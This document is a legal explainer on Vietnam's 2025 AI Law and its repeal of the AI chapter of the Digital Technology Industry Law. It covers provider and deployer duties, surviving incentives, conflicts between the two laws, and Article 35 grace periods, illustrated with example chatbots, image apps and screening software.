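Suppose a furniture retailer in Hanoi uses a customer-service chatbot that a software firm sells under its own brand. The chatbot answers questions in text and sends customers short videos in which a cloned voice imitates the retailer's real spokesman. The software firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

Under Chapter IV, the software firm had to tell customers that they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious. It had to mark the videos only if MoST had listed that type of product. The chapter did not require either company to classify the chatbot or notify MoST before launch. The retailer had to follow the general principles, but it did not have to tell customers about the cloned voice. Both companies would have had further duties only if the chatbot had counted as high-risk or large-impact and the Government had written the requirements.

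Under the AI Law, the software firm must classify the chatbot before launch. Customer service is not on the high-risk list, but the chatbot is probably medium-risk, since a customer could mistake the cloned voice for the spokesman's own. The firm might argue that customers won't be confused if the chatbot announces that it is AI. That argument is weaker for the videos, which customers can forward to people who never saw the announcement.

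If the chatbot is medium-risk, the firm must prepare a file on the chatbot's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls, and notify MoST. The portal is supposed to issue an identification code automatically, without an approval step. But in early June 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had not opened and that nobody had announced another way to notify MoST.

The software firm must also build in the notice that customers are dealing with AI and put machine-readable marks in the videos. The retailer must add a visible or audible label to the videos with the cloned voice, unless it uses them only to train its own staff.

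If the retailer sells or runs the chatbot under its own name, it becomes the provider as well as the deployer, even though another company built the system. It must then classify, notify and mark as well as label. If the retailer had bought a text-only chatbot and added the voice cloning later, it would have to review the classification with the software firm. If the chatbot's wrong advice cost a customer money, she would have to claim under ordinary civil law, because liability without fault covers only high-risk systems.

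## Which AI rules were repealed, which remain, and which apply to a given system?

Of the two laws, only the AI Law has regulated AI systems since 1 March 2026. The DTI Law still matters to AI companies because most of its incentives remain in force. Systems already running on 1 March have until 2027 to comply with the AI Law. For those systems, the DTI Law's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI ended before the AI Law's duty starts.

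### What Article 33 removed

Article 33 of the AI Law (National Assembly of Vietnam, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025) repeals five parts of the DTI Law. It uses the verb *bãi bỏ*, which means to abolish a provision outright. The article sets no separate effective date, so the repeal took effect with the rest of the law.

| Annulled part of the DTI Law | What it did | Nearest rule in the AI Law |
|---|---|---|
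| Art. 3(9) | Defined an AI system and classed it as a digital technology product | Art. 3(2), which only defines it |
| Art. 4(7) | Promised AI the most favourable incentives | Arts. 5 and 20(1) |
| Art. 12(6) | Prohibited harmful uses of AI | Art. 7 |
| Art. 34(2)(đ) | Put some AI systems and products into the industry database | Art. 8, a separate database of AI systems |
| Chapter IV (Arts. 41 to 45) | Set principles, risk categories, notices and duties | Mainly Arts. 4, 9 to 15 and 19 |

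Two of these annulments changed less than they seem to. Article 12 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) still prohibits using any digital technology product or service to break the law, and abusing the industry's activities to harm national interests, public order or people's rights. Someone who uses a voice-cloning service for fraud therefore breaks the DTI Law even without the clause on AI.

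Similarly, without Article 3(9), AI systems no longer count automatically as digital technology products, but Article 13 still covers application software, platform software and many kinds of hardware. Most commercial AI systems fall into one of these categories, so their makers can still claim the incentives for digital products in general.

### Why law firms disagree

Baker McKenzie, writing about the October draft, and Rajah & Tann Asia, writing about the final law, both describe the old AI rules as replaced. Four weeks after the repeal, however, the Malaysian firm Rahmat Lim & Partners wrote in *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the new law complements the DTI Law, whose AI-related provisions "continue to apply alongside it".

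Article 33 repeals all of Chapter IV, with no exception for systems launched while the chapter was in force, so Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary is wrong about regulation. A company that relied on the summary might waste time working out whether its chatbot was a large-impact system, a category that no longer exists.

The summary is accurate only for the incentives, which readers of Baker McKenzie's and Rajah & Tann's descriptions could overlook. A guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster lists the DTI Law among the AI laws that companies in Vietnam should know. Investors still need to know it for the incentives, but it no longer contains the duties on AI systems that a compliance officer would look for.

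### The AI provisions that survive

Article 1(1) of the DTI Law still lists AI among the law's subjects, alongside semiconductors and digital assets. The listing imposes no duties, but it shows that the Assembly kept AI in its industrial policy when it removed AI regulation from the law.

**Article 18(3)** has more practical value because it requires local authorities to support people working on projects to research and produce AI systems, semiconductor chips and key digital products. The support covers part of the cost of training and of hiring highly qualified staff. Provincial People's Councils, the elected local assemblies, set the conditions and amounts and pay from their own budgets, so the same AI company could receive more in one province than in another.

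Article 33 also leaves in place the special investment incentives for AI in Article 28 and the income-tax exemption in Article 49(3). Other incentives don't depend on the term "AI system". The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 353/2025/ND-CP measures to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) confirms that makers of digital products can use the investment incentives in Article 28, the public purchasing preferences in Article 31 and the research support in Articles 16 and 17. Start-ups can use Article 29, and investors in technology zones and other infrastructure can use Articles 21 and 24.

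Decree 353 also sets the criteria for "high-quality" digital technology staff, who qualify for preferential treatment under Article 19. A Vietnamese engineer qualifies by earning at least five times the country's GDP per person over the last two years. A recent graduate qualifies with a distinction in a computing subject from one of the world's top 500 universities. The annulment does not affect these criteria, which apply to AI engineers and other programmers alike.

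The Government issued Decree 353 on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the Assembly voted to annul the AI chapter, and the decree took effect the next day, according to LuatVietnam's *4 policies on support and incentives for the digital technology industry*. Officials clearly expected the rest of the DTI Law to last. A year later the Government was still supplementing it, adding penalties through Decree 401. But the value of many incentives depends on tax, investment and science legislation, so lawmakers can change what an AI company receives without amending the DTI Law.

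The AI Law relies on these incentives. Article 20(1) entitles people and organisations working in AI to the highest incentives available under several other laws, including the law on the digital technology industry. If the Assembly had annulled every mention of AI in the DTI Law, it would have removed some of those incentives.

The repeal left the DTI Law using the term "AI system" without defining it. The AI Law introduces its own definitions with the words "In this Law", so strictly no definition applies when a company seeks an incentive reserved for AI systems. Officials will probably borrow the AI Law's definition, which is almost the same as the repealed one. A dispute is most likely over simple automation software, which its maker might call AI to get better terms.

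### When the two laws conflict

Article 50(3) of the DTI Law gives that law priority over other laws. Under Vietnam's general rule for conflicts, when two legal documents from the same body differ on the same matter, the later one applies. The Assembly passed the AI Law six months after the DTI Law, so this rule favours the AI Law.

If the Assembly had passed the AI Law without Article 33, a firm selling loan-scoring software could have claimed Chapter IV's exception for systems that help people with their work, citing the priority clause in Article 50(3). MoST could have replied that the AI Law was newer and had no such exception. MoST would probably have won, because the Assembly was free in December to depart from the clause it had written in June.

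The status of the large-impact category would have been harder to settle. A later law prevails only where the two laws differ on the same matter, and the AI Law has no rules for systems that are merely large. A court could therefore have found no conflict and held that the old category still applied. Express annulment avoids both arguments.

The DTI Law and the AI Law could still conflict over controlled testing in sandboxes. Article 8 of the DTI Law allows such testing for digital products, and Decree 353 sets out the procedure. Article 21 of the AI Law has its own provisions for AI. Both articles build on the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, but they differ in what a company gains from a test.

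Under Decree 353, a company that wants to test AI-guided delivery robots, for example, must show that its product combines different technologies, is innovative, and is either unregulated or blocked by current law. It must also have a plan for managing risks. A provincial People's Committee can approve a test within one province, while a ministry decides on a test across several. The company is exempt from certain rules during the test, which can last up to three years and be extended once for up to three more.

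Under the AI Law, the authorities may rely on the company's results to recognise a conformity assessment, or to waive, reduce or adjust the company's duties. They must handle the application under a fast-track procedure.

If a province approves the robots under Decree 353, the safer view is that the permit does not by itself suspend the company's duties under the AI Law during the test. A decree ranks below a law, and Article 21 ties any relief from those duties to test results, which the company does not have when it starts. The company could argue that the decree also implements the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, on which Article 21 relies, but the AI Law is later and more specific.

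### The 59 days of Chapter IV

Chapter IV applied from 1 January to 28 February 2026, and much of it still lacked the rules it needed to work.

Article 43 of the DTI Law left the requirements for high-risk and large-impact systems to the Government. Decree 353 would have been the natural place for them, but it covers Articles 8, 13, 19 and 20, not Article 43. The Government appears never to have issued a separate decree for them, and MoST appears never to have issued the list of products that needed a mark under Article 44. These rules would have expired within weeks, so neither had much reason to write them.

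For those 59 days, companies had no specific requirements to meet for high-risk systems, and AI-made products did not need a mark. But providers had to tell people they were dealing with AI, and the general principles and the ban on harmful uses also applied.

Chapter IV had no fines of its own, and Decree 401's penalties came almost ten months after the chapter ended. A provider that ignored the notice duty in January 2026 therefore ran little risk of punishment, unless failing to give notice also broke another law, such as consumer protection rules.

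### Three systems and three launch dates

The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026 under Article 34, except where Article 35 provides otherwise. Article 35 gives providers and deployers of systems already in operation extra time to meet their "compliance obligations": 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, and 12 months in all other fields. Systems launched on or after 1 March have no grace period.

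| System | Launch | Under Chapter IV | Must comply with the AI Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chatbot that asks patients about symptoms | November 2025 | 1 January to 28 February 2026 | By 1 September 2027 |
| App that makes images | January 2026 | Launch to 28 February 2026 | By 1 March 2027 |
| Software that screens job applicants | April 2026 | Never | From launch |

**The hospital chatbot** started before either set of AI rules applied. As worded, Article 44 required its provider to tell patients in January and February that they were talking to AI, unless this was obvious. The provider and the hospital now have until 1 September 2027 to meet the AI Law's duties, including classification and a new notice.

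The provider of the image app had no marking duty in January and has until 1 March 2027 to add machine-readable marks. If the company had waited until 1 March 2026 to launch the app, it would have had no grace period, so the law rewarded companies that released products quickly in February.

**The screening software** was the hardest to classify because its provider had to do so before Decree 142 and the list of high-risk systems existed, using only Article 9's general test of significant damage. Software that can cause someone to miss out on a job might well meet that test.

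A careful provider could therefore have treated the software as high-risk and carried out a conformity assessment before release, then found from the list that the assessment was unnecessary. The provider also had to notify MoST, whose portal was not yet open. Companies that launched in March and April were bound by the law immediately but had no official way to meet part of it.

Article 35 also leaves unclear which older systems count as healthcare, education or finance systems. A bank's credit model clearly belongs to finance, but the bank might also use a chatbot to answer its employees' questions about holidays. The chatbot would have 18 months to comply if the category depends on the user's industry, but only 12 if it depends on the system's function.

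The other is how much a company can change a system before it becomes a new one. Suppose the hospital replaces the model inside its chatbot in June 2026 and lets the new version suggest treatments. A change that adds risk calls for a new classification, but Article 35 has no test for whether such a change also ends the grace period. The hospital could argue that its chatbot has been running since November 2025, while MoST could argue that a system giving medical advice first started in June. MoST's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a company could avoid the law until 2027 by adding every new product to an old one.

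### The gap in the notice duty

The old notice duty ended on 28 February 2026, but the hospital chatbot's provider need not meet the new one until September 2027. It could have removed its notice on 1 March 2026 and left patients without one for 18 months without breaking a specific AI rule in either law. For providers in most other fields, the gap is 12 months.

Article 35 requires providers and deployers to perform their obligations "within" the time limits. A provider that adds the notice on the last day meets this requirement, so the authorities have no basis for punishing it earlier, even if the time is meant for finishing preparations and does not excuse companies from starting them.

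A more serious objection is that VCI Legal reads Decree 142 as allowing no grace period for marks and labels. If that reading covers older systems, the image app would have had to start marking its images ten months before the deadline in Article 35. But a decree cannot shorten a period that a law grants, and Article 35 makes no exception for transparency duties.

Article 35 probably postpones deployers' labelling duties, because it postpones the obligations of deployers as well as providers and does not distinguish between duties about systems and duties about content. There is still a better argument for early labelling by deployers, since their duties in Article 11 concern the content they publish as well as the system that made it. If a company uses an old app to make and publish a realistic video of a real politician in July 2026, the video is new content, and it is not obvious that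 the app's age should excuse a missing label. A company would take little risk by adding labels early.

### Bans, incidents and compensation before 2027

The prohibitions in Article 7 very probably bind older systems already. Article 35 postpones only the compliance obligations of providers and deployers, whereas the prohibitions cover anyone who develops, provides, deploys or uses AI for a forbidden purpose. A company may need the 18-month grace period to write technical files or redesign a system for human oversight, but not to stop a forbidden use such as exploiting children. If the grace period covered the prohibitions, a provider could keep running a system built for that use until 2027, while an ordinary user of the same system would break the law immediately.

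The wording leaves some room for the opposite view, because the law does not define "compliance obligations" and obeying a ban is a form of compliance. Two of the prohibitions also depend on postponed duties. Article 7(5) forbids hiding information that a company must disclose, but the hospital chatbot's provider does not yet have to disclose that the chatbot is AI. Article 7(4) forbids disabling the human oversight that the law requires, but older high-risk systems do not need that oversight yet. These two bans will have full effect on older systems only when the grace periods end.

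Until then, the state's main safeguard is Article 35(2). It lets older systems keep running, but the authority in charge of AI can order one to pause or shut down if it finds a risk of serious damage. The authority may have trouble finding out about such risks because providers and deployers can also postpone their duty to report serious incidents. It would have to rely on complaints, the press, its own inspections or voluntary reports from companies.

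It is less certain whether the grace period also delays compensation. Suppose a surgical robot that a hospital has used since 2025 injures a patient in October 2026, although everyone operated it correctly. The robot is on the high-risk list, so Article 29 would normally require the hospital to compensate the patient. The hospital could argue that the grace period postpones this obligation, like its others, until September 2027. The patient could reply that compensation is a consequence of the harm, not a step towards compliance, and that the hospital needed no time to prepare for it. The patient's reading fits the purpose of a grace period better, but Article 35 does not mention compensation, so a court would have to decide.
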